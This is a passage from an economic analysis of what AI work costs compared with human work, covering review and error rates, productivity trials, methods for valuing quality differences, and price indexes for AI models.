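In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The formula is therefore wrong to assume that a review that finds an error always leads to a correct result.

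In the second study, participants judged whether the answers to finished tasks were right. They saw the agent's work in one of three formats: a flowchart of its steps, a text with links to the evidence, or a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Format | Wrong answers spotted | Time on wrong answers | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 7.1 minutes | 92% |
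| Text with links | 52% | 4.9 minutes | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 9.0 minutes | 100% |

Each format was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the differences between formats. The participants also talked while they worked, which lengthened their times. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the steps but doesn't show what went wrong within them, which may be why it did worst.

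For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features into a new display and compared it with the standard one. The agent now ran on GPT-5, half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes to check each answer. They judged 73% of the answers correctly with the standard display and 77% with the new one, taking just under four minutes per answer with either. The detailed results imply that they caught only 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, and that the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants who missed an error were also more confident with the new display than with the standard one (4.8 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale).

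If the invoice reviewer caught only 54% of wrong batches, the cost would rise from $36.20 to $51.32, or 73% of the human cost. Even if the review took four minutes and cost $4, the total would be $43.32.

A bookkeeper who knows the suppliers should do better than volunteers who check facts about an aquarium. But the volunteers knew they were being tested, and several said they would make less effort in everyday life. Half the answers they checked also contained an error. A reviewer who finds one bad batch in fifty has less reason to stay alert, and as models improve, the remaining errors may be harder to spot. A company should therefore not assume that d stays the same when p rises. It can measure d by planting known errors in some batches and counting how many the reviewers find.

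Whether reviewers check AI output also depends on their own incentives. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* presents a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the output, or delegate it without checking. The worker chooses by weighing effort against the personal consequences of a mistake. Because the benefit to the worker is proportional to how much of the work is delegated, the best choice is to delegate all of it or none. Two workers who differ only slightly in their ability to find errors may therefore behave completely differently.

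Suppose the person who reviews the invoices also has to redo the bad ones. A missed error costs the company $200, but the reviewer might get only a mild complaint months later, and can avoid an hour of extra work by not looking closely. In the model, this can happen even if the reviewer is not lazy and does not trust the AI too much. The model also implies that a better AI can leave the company worse off if it leads some workers to stop checking. These conclusions follow from assumptions about rational workers and do not show how common the problem is.

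### Measuring the time people spend

Workers are not a reliable source on how much time AI saves them. METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, timed 16 developers on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, chance decided whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Part of the time went into writing instructions, waiting for the AI, and reviewing and cleaning up code that the developers often rejected in the end. (The few freelancers who were 17.7% slower when AI did their whole task also lost time to review and debugging.)

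The result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and current models are far better. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, although both estimates were consistent with no effect. The true savings were probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR concluded that it had to redesign the experiment.

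The more lasting finding is the gap between the developers' estimates of their time and the recorded times. A company that asks its staff how long they spend reviewing AI output may get an answer wrong enough to reverse the cost comparison between AI and human work. The company should instead time a sample of the work from the first instruction to the accepted result.

### Long tasks

Dividing by the success rate gives alarming results for long tasks. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. Its success rate on a task that takes a person t hours is then

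2^(−t/H)

where H is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model in 2025 to explain the pattern in METR's measurements. If an attempt costs c for each hour of human work it replaces, the cost per success is c·t·2^(t/H), while the human cost is the hourly rate times t.

The following table uses a half-life of eight hours, an AI cost of $2 and a human cost of $60 for each hour of work, with free and perfect checking.

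| Length of task | Success rate | AI cost per success | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | $2.18 | $60 |
| 8 hours | 50% | $32 | $480 |
| 40 hours | 3% | $2,560 | $2,400 |
| 80 hours | 0.1% | $163,840 | $4,800 |

The AI is cheaper for tasks of up to about 39 hours. Halving the price of an attempt would raise that limit by only one half-life, to 47 hours, whereas doubling the half-life would double the limit. If a person spends 12 minutes checking each hour's worth of work, an attempt costs $14 an hour instead of $2, and the AI is cheaper only up to 17 hours.

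In practice, a company would split up an 80-hour task rather than pay for a thousand attempts at it. If a 40-hour task consists of five eight-hour parts, and someone can check each part before the next one starts, each part takes two attempts on average. The whole task then costs $160 in AI runs, or $1,120 with review, compared with $2,400 for a person. Splitting works for software with good tests, but less well for something like a business strategy, where a mistake in the first part may become visible only in the last and someone has to pass the context from one part to the next.

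The assumption of a constant failure rate is also too pessimistic for agents that notice and fix their own mistakes, because an early mistake then doesn't have to ruin the task. If some long tasks are easy and others impossible, the average success rate also falls more slowly than the formula predicts, although retries on the impossible ones are wasted. In GDPval, the models' win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and declined steadily with length. This fits the general direction of the formula, but it is also compatible with many other formulas.

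### Errors that repeat

Retries help only with failures that happen by chance. If each attempt at an invoice batch has a 70% chance of success, at least one of three attempts succeeds 97% of the time. If the agent always succeeds on 70% of batches and always fails on the rest, retrying a failed batch never helps. A company can check which case is closer to its own by running the agent several times on the same 50 batches and seeing whether the same ones fail.

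Repeated mistakes also undermine checks that compare one AI answer with another. Suppose a blurred scan makes "net 60" look like "net 30". Five runs may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would give the company false confidence. Erol and colleagues tested majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer wins. They found that the improvement rarely justified the extra cost.

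A separate AI reviewer can still be good value because it is cheap. Suppose it costs $1 a batch, catches 60% of the wrong batches and raises no false alarms. Without any human review, a batch would cost $37.80, slightly more than the $36.20 with a human reviewer who catches 90%. If the company uses both, with the AI reviewer going first, the cost depends on whether they miss the same errors. If they miss errors independently, only 1.2% of batches contain an escaped error and the cost falls to $32.52. If the AI reviewer catches only errors that the person would have found anyway, 3% of batches still contain an escaped error and the cost is $35.04. That is still less than with human review alone, because the batches the AI reviewer rejects go straight back to the worker and need no human review.

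Errors can also repeat across batches. A worker's slips tend to be scattered, while an update to the model may introduce the same mistake into every batch with a certain kind of contract. If the mistake affects 20 batches a month, costs $200 each time and goes unnoticed for six months, the company loses $24,000. The average error rate over several years might still look acceptable. Once somebody finds a repeated error, though, it is easier to correct than scattered ones, because the company can search for every contract of that kind and fix the agent's instructions once.

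## Putting a value on the quality difference that remains

After counting review, rework and the expected damage from errors, a company knows what a usable result costs from the AI and from a worker. Two usable results can still differ in quality. For example, the worker might return a batch of invoices with a note that one supplier keeps overcharging, while the AI returns the same batch without the note.

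Suppose the company buys this work as a service. A bookkeeping firm charges $60 a batch and an AI service charges $15, and both prices include the cost of checking and errors. If the company switches to the AI service, the price it pays falls by 75%, before adjusting for any remaining difference in quality.

A statistician who links the AI service into the price index treats the whole $45 gap as a difference in quality and records no price fall, while one who compares the two prices directly records a fall of 75%. If a bookkeeper would add the missing notes to an AI batch for $20, the company can get the old quality for $35, 42% less than before.

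People who agree on the $20 can still calculate different percentages. The 42% is the fall in the price of a batch with notes. A batch without notes would have been worth $40 at the old prices and now costs $15, a fall of 62.5%. The saving is $25 in both cases, but the starting amounts differ, so anyone who publishes a percentage should state which kind of batch it refers to.

### Four ways to value the difference

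The $20 is a repair cost, which is what it takes to bring one output up to the quality of the other. A company can measure it by giving a bookkeeper twenty AI batches and timing how long it takes to add the missing notes. A company that could have the notes for $20 and doesn't buy them must think they are worth less than that. Its quality-adjusted price has therefore fallen by between 42%, the figure if the notes were worth the full $20, and 75%, the figure if they were worth nothing.

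Repair works well for a missing summary but badly for a legal memo that rests on the wrong argument, because a lawyer would have to rewrite the memo. Once the repair costs more than the $45 gap, buying the better version is cheaper. Some differences favor the AI. If it finishes overnight and earns the company a $5 early-payment discount, the net quality difference is $15 and the price has fallen by 50%.

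Market prices can supply a value if buyers can get the same feature elsewhere. The $45 gap between the human and AI prices can't supply it, because that gap combines the quality difference with the company's actual savings. Suppose some bookkeepers charge $60 for a batch with notes and others charge $48 for one without. Buyers then pay $12 for the notes. Adding that to the AI's $15 price gives $27 for a batch with notes, which is 55% less than $60. A hedonic regression can estimate the prices of many features at once. But the $12 is a market price, and a particular company might value the notes at $50 or nothing.

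The company could instead value the notes by what they lead to. If the notes on one batch in 50 lead it to renegotiate with a supplier, and each renegotiation saves $500, the notes are worth an average of $10 a batch. This method comes closest to measuring what the company cares about, but it takes months of records, and someone has to judge whether the company would have noticed the overcharging without the notes.

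| Method | Value of the notes | Price fall for a batch with notes | Price fall for a batch without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | $45 | 0% | 0% |
| Repair cost | $20 | 42% | 63% |
| Market price of the feature | $12 | 55% | 69% |
| Later outcomes | $10 | 58% | 70% |
| Direct comparison | $0 | 75% | 75% |

The two prices are the same in every row, so the method alone decides the answer.

If the company can't measure any of these values, its choice still shows roughly how much it values the quality difference. A company that knowingly picks the $15 service thinks the difference is worth at most $45, while one that stays with the bookkeepers thinks it is worth more. For the company that switches, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by between 0% and 75%, or by more than 75% if it prefers the AI's version.

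A history of price changes can narrow the range. Suppose human work costs $60, and 20 out of 100 companies switched to the AI service when it charged $40. Another 40 switched when its price dropped to $15. The first 20 value the quality difference at no more than $20, and the other 40 value it at between $20 and $45. The average for all 60 is between $13 and $37, so their price, adjusted for the lower quality, has fallen by 14% to 53%. This assumes that every company knew about the AI service from the start and switched as soon as it was worthwhile.

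### Generic drugs

Economists have faced the same choice when buyers of ordinary goods switched to cheaper suppliers. When a drug's patent expires, other manufacturers can sell copies, called generics, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) certifies as equivalent to the original. *Generics and New Goods in Pharmaceutical Price Indexes* (Griliches and Cockburn, 1993) reports that generics usually start out 30% to 50% cheaper and often cost only a quarter of the original price within about two years. It also reports that the maker of the branded drug usually doesn't cut its price, and that a fair number of buyers stay with the brand.

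For cephalexin, an antibiotic that lost its patent in April 1987, Griliches and Cockburn calculated price indexes over 45 months. An index that linked the generics in as new products, much as the official index did, rose by 14%. An index that treated branded and generic versions as the same product fell by 53%. Their preferred index fell by 48%.

Only part of the distance between the two extremes comes from the treatment of quality. The index that rose also added the generics late and kept their weight fixed while their sales grew, which accounted for about 42% of the distance three years after the generics appeared.

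The preferred index requires a reservation price, the highest price at which a buyer would have chosen the generic over the brand. Anyone who switched has a reservation price between the two actual prices. Griliches and Cockburn had little evidence on how buyers were spread over that range, so they assumed an even spread, which means that, on average, half the price gap reflects a difference in quality. For the invoices, half the gap is $22.50, and the price of a batch with notes falls by 37.5%.

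Griliches and Cockburn also found that the generics' market share rose sharply in the first six months to a year, although the price gap hardly changed. Many of the people who switched late had probably only just learned about the generic or come to trust it, rather than being especially attached to the brand, as the reasoning about the 100 companies would imply. Griliches and Cockburn therefore counted a price fall for late switchers too, even in months when no price changed. They advised statistical agencies to count at least half of such a price gap as a real price difference.

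Since the mid-1990s, the BLS has gone further by treating a generic drug as identical to the brand, according to The American Prospect's *NYT Confuses Drug Price Story*. A generic at a fifth of the brand's price therefore counts as an 80% price fall. The change lowered measured inflation for prescription drugs by two to three percentage points. Direct comparison is reasonable for drugs because the FDA certifies that the generic is equivalent to the brand, but no one provides such a certificate for an AI's legal memo.

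### Discount stores

A discount store may sell the same box of cereal as a supermarket but have fewer staff and be a longer drive away. When a store that charges $0.80 for an item replaces one that charges $1.00 in the CPI sample, linking keeps the 20-cent difference out of the index. One of two estimates of the resulting bias in Reinsdorf (1993), *The Effect of Outlet Price Differentials on the U.S. Consumer Price Index*, compares the official indexes for a set of foods with the average prices shoppers paid. From 1980 to 1989, the indexes rose by 4.2% a year and the average prices by 2.1%. Reinsdorf called the difference, about two percentage points a year, an upper bound on the bias because it treats lower prices as a pure saving even if service is worse.

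The other estimate compared stores entering the sample with the stores they replaced. Food prices in the new stores were 1.23% lower, and since the BLS replaced its samples about every five years, the bias comes to only 0.25 percentage points a year. This estimate also leaves out any change in service. The two estimates differ by a factor of eight, so the size of the bias was still quite uncertain.

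It can be hard to tell which version of a service is better. During the 1980s, self-service grew from about half of gasoline sales to about 80%, and it cost around 15% less than having an attendant fill the tank. Drivers lost the attendant but left sooner, so Reinsdorf doubted that quality had fallen much. Similarly, a client who asks an AI service about a tax form may miss the accountant but be glad not to wait for a call back.

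Hausman and Leibtag (2005), in *CPI Bias from Supercenters*, counted the whole price gap between superstores and supermarkets as a gain to shoppers. They used thousands of households' recorded purchases of 20 kinds of food in 34 American markets from 1998 to 2001. Superstores such as Walmart were 27% cheaper on average, and their share of food spending grew from 10.9% to 16.9%. An index of the prices that households actually paid rose by 0.32 to 0.42 percentage points a year less than indexes built roughly the way the Bureau of Labor Statistics builds its own. Official food inflation was 2.29% a year, so the bias was about a seventh of that rate or more.

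Hausman and Leibtag argue mainly from market share. If worse service exactly canceled out the lower prices, Walmart would not gain customers so quickly wherever it opened. Supermarkets also cut their prices when Walmart arrived, which suggests that they were losing shoppers to a better deal. Hausman and Leibtag accept that the argument has limits. They write that if the new store were a Starbucks, it would be hard to maintain that its more expensive coffee was no better.

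In *Comment on "CPI Bias from Supercenters"*, Reinsdorf (2009) accepted the average price paid as a reasonable benchmark but thought a perfect index would make some adjustment for quality. Superstores are often farther away and have a smaller selection, and some charge a membership fee. Supermarkets probably also sell more of the expensive varieties, such as organic meat, which would exaggerate the price gap. Reinsdorf doubted that these problems could explain the whole bias.

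The reply also argues that the rule of counting half the gap as quality adjusts too much. If many buyers of generics were almost willing to pay for the brand, its maker could win them back with a small price cut. Brand makers seldom try this, so most people who switch probably care little about the brand. The same test could work for AI. If bookkeepers who cut their price from $60 to $50 win back many of the clients they lost to the AI service, those clients value the human version at least $35 more than the AI version. If hardly anyone returns, most of the clients who left value the difference at less than $35.

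*New Evidence on Outlet Substitution Effects in Consumer Price Index Data* (Greenlees and McClelland, 2011), a later BLS study, gives another reason for caution. It adjusted for characteristics such as brand and organic certification. Shoppers in the sample moved to cheaper stores but also to better items, and the higher item quality offset most of the cheaper stores' effect on average prices.

### Imported parts

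Productivity statistics were biased in a similar way when American factories switched to foreign suppliers. *Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing*, by Houseman, Kurz and colleagues, reports that imports grew from 17% of the materials American manufacturers used in 1997 to 25% in 2007. Price indexes tracked each supplier's prices separately, so they missed most of the saving from switching.

That saving depended heavily on how closely Houseman and colleagues matched the products. Within narrow product categories, imports from developing countries cost 63% less than imports from advanced ones. Among importers that already bought a product from an advanced country and added a supplier in a developing one, the difference was 44%. A statistical model intended to remove quality differences reduced it to 25%.

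The model estimated quality indirectly, partly from whether larger exporters in a product category charged higher prices. Its results were sometimes wrong, as when it produced prices for Mexico 60% above those of advanced countries, although industry studies had found Mexican auto parts to be 20% to 30% cheaper. Comparing purchases by the same importer is cruder but easier to trust. A company can make a similar comparison for AI by looking only at work it has bought from both a person and an AI.

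Houseman and colleagues calculate the overall price change by multiplying the discount by the change in the cheap supplier's share of the work. If a company moves a fifth of its invoice batches from the $60 service to the $15 one, and prices are otherwise constant, its average price falls by 0.2 × 75%, or 15%, under direct comparison. With the $20 repair cost included, it falls by 0.2 × 42%, or about 8%, and under linking it again shows no change.

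When a price index misses a fall in the price of what a business buys, the statistics show productivity growth that did not happen. Suppose the company moves all 100 of its batches to the AI service, and its bill drops from $6,000 to $1,500. If the price index does not change, the company appears to be buying a quarter as much bookkeeping as before. Because its own output is the same, it also appears more productive, though it has mostly just found a cheaper supplier. Houseman and colleagues estimate that offshoring inflated manufacturing productivity growth in this way by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, and growth in value added, which is output minus purchased inputs, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Outside the computer industry, this error may have accounted for a fifth to a half of the measured growth in value added.

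### Medicine and public services

These three cases had prices on both sides, but medical prices are a poor guide to quality because patients often can't judge a treatment and insurers pay much of the bill. *Are Medical Prices Declining?* (Cutler, McClellan and colleagues, 1998) therefore compares two price indexes for heart attack treatment between 1983 and 1994. One follows the prices of particular medical services, as the CPI did, while the other follows the cost of treating a heart attack, adjusted for how well patients do.

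In a follow-up paper, *Pricing Heart Attack Treatments* (1999), Cutler, McClellan and colleagues estimated that a traditional price index rose about 3% a year faster than general inflation. A corrected index of medical services rose perhaps 1% to 2% a year faster. Once they counted the improvement in health, the price fell by 1% to 2% a year relative to general inflation.

The hardest step is working out how much of the improvement came from the treatment. Suppose treatment costs $4,000 more than it used to, patients live three months longer, and a year of life is worth $60,000. The extra months are worth $15,000. If the treatment accounts for half of that gain, its benefit is $7,500, which exceeds the added cost, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen. If it accounts for only a fifth, because people also smoke less, its benefit is $3,000 and the quality-adjusted price has risen.

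When AI work has a measurable goal, a company can value the quality difference by comparing results. Suppose a company pays $10 for a person to write a payment reminder and $1 for an AI to do it, and that the human letters bring in $6 more each, on average, because more customers pay. Adding the lost $6 to the AI's cost gives $7, so the AI saves 30%, rather than the 90% calculated from the writing costs alone. The company has to choose at random which customers get which letter, so that neither the person nor the AI gets the customers who are more likely to pay.

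Public services usually have no selling price. They make up around 20% of the UK's gross domestic product, and *The Atkinson review* (2005) recommended ways to measure their output. One of its main principles is that statisticians should adjust output for quality, taking account of how much the service contributes to the outcome. For example, the police should get credit for a fall in crime only to the extent that they caused it. *Progress in implementing the Atkinson review recommendations* (2009) estimates that better measurement added 5.1 percentage points to the growth of government output between 1995 and 2005.

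British statisticians usually combine different services by weighting each one by its cost. Like linking, this treats a difference in cost as a difference in quality, so it can hide a saving completely. Suppose a health service replaces 100 appointments at £60 with 100 online consultations at £15 that help patients just as much. Spending and cost-weighted output both fall by 75%, so measured productivity does not change.

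ONS's *National Statistician's independent review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) keeps Atkinson's principles but recommends giving equal weight to services that have equal value but different costs. It scheduled the change for healthcare in spring 2025. In the example, output would then stay the same and productivity would quadruple. The ONS counts this as a cost saving and adjusts separately for quality only if value also changes, such as when patients' health improves more. Someone still has to establish that the online consultation is as good, and if they are wrong, a cut in service will appear in the statistics as a gain in efficiency.

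The quality adjustments depend on weights that no market provides. For the courts, the review gives reoffending a weight of 40% and the speed of cases 60%. If reoffending improves by 5% and speed worsens by 5%, quality falls by 1%. With the weights reversed, it rises by 1%. The review says the weights should reflect society's preferences as objectively as possible, but people who care more about reoffending than delay could reasonably reject the result. A company that scores AI work on accuracy, speed and tone has the same problem on a smaller scale, and should check whether its conclusion holds under different weights.

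The review also suggests a way to value prevention that works well for AI. A preventive service is worth the reduction in the chance that people will need a later service, multiplied by the cost of that later service. If a careful contract check lowers the chance of a $10,000 dispute from 3% to 1%, it is worth $200 more than a careless one, even if both contracts look equally good when they are delivered.

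### Three grades of translation

Translation is unusual because buyers can often choose between a human translation, a machine translation corrected by a person, and uncorrected machine output. An analyst can use the prices of these options to try several ways of valuing the quality difference on the same text.

Suppose a 1,000-word product manual has three hypothetical prices: $200 for a human translation, $120 for a corrected AI translation and $1 for the raw AI output. The $119 difference between the two AI versions is what someone actually charges to repair the raw output. If the corrected version is as good as the human one, the price of a professional translation has fallen by 40%. Comparing the raw output with the human translation would give a fall of 99.5%. If buyers who know both versions would pay $30 more for the human translation than for the corrected one, the comparable AI-assisted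 price is $150 and the fall is only 25%.

The value of the quality difference also depends on the text. Raw machine translation may be good enough for someone who only wants to know whether a foreign email is urgent, but a machine-translated advertising slogan may be too dull to use even after correction. A single estimate of the change in translation prices would therefore average buyers who save almost the whole cost with buyers who save nothing.

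The email reader probably didn't save $199, either. If that person would have paid at most $5 to have the email translated, the gain from a $1 translation is $4. Without the machine, the reader would have left the email untranslated rather than pay a human $200. Multiplying $199 by a million such emails would count $199 million in savings on human translations that nobody would have bought.

Market prices can also misstate the cost of correcting machine output. Suppose an agency pays translators 60% of their normal rate for corrections that take 80% of the normal time. The corrected version is then cheaper partly because the translators earn less per hour. If the machine improves and corrections take only 20% of the normal time, the same 60% rate overstates their cost. Timing the work would reveal both problems.

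Many buyers also can't read the translations they pay for. A manual that leaves out the "not" in "do not open while hot" may still read smoothly. Before relying on the price difference, a buyer could have independent translators review unlabeled samples of all three grades. For a manual, an even better test would be to have someone in the target country try to operate the machine with it.

### When the gap has other causes

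Linking would be correct if buyers knew what they were getting and could switch freely, because nobody would then pay $45 more for a service that was not worth it. But some companies pay for bookkeepers because they don't know that the AI would do the job as well, so the price gap exaggerates the quality difference. Others buy the AI service without noticing that it does the job worse, in which case the gap understates the difference.

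Hausman and Leibtag's argument from market share applies only to the first kind of ignorance. A shopper can see that the cereal is the same, so Walmart's growth is good evidence that it offers better value. A company that can't judge a contract may switch to AI because the contract is cheap and looks professional. If thousands of companies do that, the AI's market share rises quickly, but this is weak evidence of quality until the first disputes reach court.

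A price gap can also persist because buyers are slow to switch. Houseman and colleagues mention a study of computer chip production suggesting that firms moved slowly to cheaper foreign plants because they had already spent so much on their own. A company with trained staff, a long contract or software built around its bookkeepers has similar reasons to delay switching to AI. If the AI's share keeps growing for years while the price gap and quality stay the same, slow adjustment is a more likely explanation than a sudden loss of interest in human service.

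An introductory price may not last. Suppose the AI service charges $15 a batch in the first year and $40 in the next two. The three-year average is $31.67, or $51.67 with the $20 repair cost, so the company saves 14% over the three years, compared with 42% at the first-year price. Leaving the service after the first year may be expensive if the bookkeepers have found other clients. A buyer should ask how long the price is guaranteed and what it would cost to return to the bookkeepers.

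A company can run a small experiment to separate how much a department values quality from how well it judges it. The company offers the department both versions of the work, unlabeled, and lets it keep, say, $20 of the saving if it takes the cheaper one. By varying the amount, the company learns how much the department values the better version. It then marks the errors in each version and repeats the offer. If the choices change, the department had partly misjudged the versions the first time, and the second set of choices gives a better estimate of what the quality is worth.

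## Measuring how the price of AI changes over time

A cost comparison between a worker and an AI system can go out of date within months, because developers keep replacing their models. To update it, an analyst needs to know how fast the price of AI is changing. Published estimates of the annual price decline range from 7% to more than 90%, mostly because they measure different things.

The price per token is what a customer pays for a given amount of text. The price of a fixed score is the least a buyer can pay for AI that scores at least that well on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. The price per completed task depends on the price per token, how many tokens the model uses, and how often it succeeds.

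The price per token can stay the same while the price of a given score falls and the price of a run rises. Suppose that last year an agent used 500,000 tokens on each invoice batch, and its model cost $4 per million tokens, so a run cost $2. The old model still costs $4 this year, and the developer now sells two new ones as well. The small one scores just as well as the old model and costs $0.40 per million tokens. If it uses as many tokens as the old model, the price of last year's score has fallen by 90%. The large one costs $4 per million tokens and gets more batches right, but it uses 1.5 million tokens on each, so a company that switches to it pays $6 a run, three times as much as before.

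### A hedonic index for AI models

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares matched-model and hedonic indexes for models that customers' software sends requests to through an API (application programming interface). The data are 21,024 monthly list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly recovered from archived web pages. Each price is for a million tokens, three quarters of them input and one quarter output.

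A hedonic index needs a measure of quality, and no single benchmark covers all the models. Zhu therefore combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability number for each of 782 models. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams. If s is a model's score on a benchmark, as a share of the maximum, then

log(s / (1 − s)) = a·(θ − d) + error

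Here θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score about 73%, and a model two units above it about 88%. Zhu put old and new models on the same scale by using ten benchmarks, called anchors, that had enough scores from both.

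Zhu then regressed log price on capability and a dummy for each month. A single regression would have held the value of capability constant over the whole period, which was Pakes's objection to time dummies. Zhu therefore fitted a separate regression for each 13-month window and joined the latest monthly change from each. The value of capability changed a lot. In one version of the estimates, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the first window and 1.9 times as much in the last.

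From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year (0.07 in logs). The main hedonic index fell by 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59% (0.11 to 0.89 in logs).

The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, by 0.07 a year in logs. Over the same period, their average capability rose by about one and a half standard deviations. At the prices buyers were paying for capability, that improvement alone should have raised the average price by 0.58 a year. Adjusted for capability, the price therefore fell by 0.51 a year, the difference between 0.58 and 0.07.

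Matched-model indexes miss this because developers seldom cut the price of an existing model and usually release a better one at a similar price. They missed the progress of Intel's chips after 2010 for the same reason. In February and September 2025, which together account for half of the total fall, models already on sale moved the hedonic index by at most 0.002. The falls came from new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini in February and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September.

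The 40% is therefore an average of a few sudden drops, and it depends on which months the calculation includes. Starting one month later lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although the interval for those months is wide enough to include a moderate fall or rise.

The first version of Zhu's paper used data through August 2026 and reported a fall in prices of 0.73 a year. Only the August prices came from live web pages, and nearly all the listings changed with the source. For the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Much of the apparent fall in August therefore came from the change of source, and the November version leaves that month out. A company that tracks its own AI costs could make the same mistake by switching price lists partway through.

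### Distances between models

Zhu's capability numbers are estimates, and the measured fall in price depends on how Zhu handles their errors. The main index uses twenty plausible capability values for each model, drawn without regard to its price. Drawing them this way weakens the measured link between capability and price, which makes the fall look slower. A standard correction for measurement error gives 0.75 a year, and ignoring the errors gives 0.89. Zhu does not know which of the three estimates is right.

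Some of the benchmark scores may also be too high, because benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then have seen the answers before the test. Zhu checked whether the anchors worked differently for models released in different years, and six of the nine anchors that could be checked did. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but other differences between models from different years could also explain it.

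Dropping these six anchors hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the price index much more. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998, where 1 would mean an identical order.

| How Zhu treated errors in capability | Yearly log fall, all ten anchors | Yearly log fall, six anchors dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (main index) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Standard correction | 0.75 | 0.35 |
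| Errors ignored | 0.89 | 0.38 |

A price index can change even when the ranking of models stays the same, because the index uses the distances between their capability scores. Suppose two old models cost $2 and $4, and a new, better one also costs $4. On a scale where their capabilities are 1, 2 and 3, one extra unit doubled the price among the old models. The new model would have cost $8 at the old prices, so the price fell by 50%. On a scale where their capabilities are 1, 3 and 4, the new model is still one unit ahead of the better old one, but doubling the price took two units, so one unit raises it by only 41%. The new model would have cost $5.66 at the old prices, so the price fell by 29%.

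Something similar happened in Zhu's data. Without the six anchors, the models on sale still improved by about one and a half standard deviations, but the value of each standard deviation fell by about half in the two lower rows of the table. The drop in the main index, from 0.51 to 0.34, is small enough to be due to chance.

The six versions give central estimates of between 29% and 59% for the yearly fall in prices, but two of the intervals include no fall. Every central estimate is still at least 4.7 times the matched-model rate, so the evidence that the matched-model rate understates the fall is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

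Some adjustments, such as dividing price by a capability score, also need a scale with a meaningful zero. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft on AI in national accounts, tracks the launch prices of leading models from March 2023 to March 2026. The price per token fell by 24.5% a year, although the uncertainty interval includes a small rise. The price divided by the model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index fell by 38.5% a year. Both trends come from only 19 launches.

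Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 on that index, and GPT-5 scores 150. If both cost the same per token, GPT-5's price per point would be 13% lower. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave the differences between models unchanged, but the scores would become 30 and 50, and GPT-5's price per point would then be 40% lower. Zhu's regression avoids this problem because it uses only differences in capability.

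### The cheapest way to reach a fixed score

Researchers can avoid putting a value on capability by choosing a benchmark score and tracking what it costs to reach. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study that Emberson and Roodman did for Epoch AI. The study uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach it at different dates, comparing different settings for how long a model reasons. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

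One of Roodman and Bye's examples is a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A model that OpenAI released on January 31, 2025 could reach that score at an average cost of 30 cents per question. (They call the model o3, but OpenAI released o3-mini that day.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question, a drop they calculate as 725-fold.

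That works out to roughly 80-fold a year, far above the average, because the cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a developer can charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. The rate also depends on the kind of test, ranging from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics.

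In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat slower fall of about 5- to 10-fold a year. They calculated what each model cost to run on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price on offer, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. They then regressed log cost on score and time, including only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

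| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A figure below 1 means that the cost rose, so the software result is consistent with no fall in cost. That result is based on only 13 data points, which is unfortunate because fixing software is the closest of the three to paid work.

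Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price of achieving a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but it measured price per token. A newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens to reason through a question. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimates partly to counting those tokens, and partly to including more models and leaving out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

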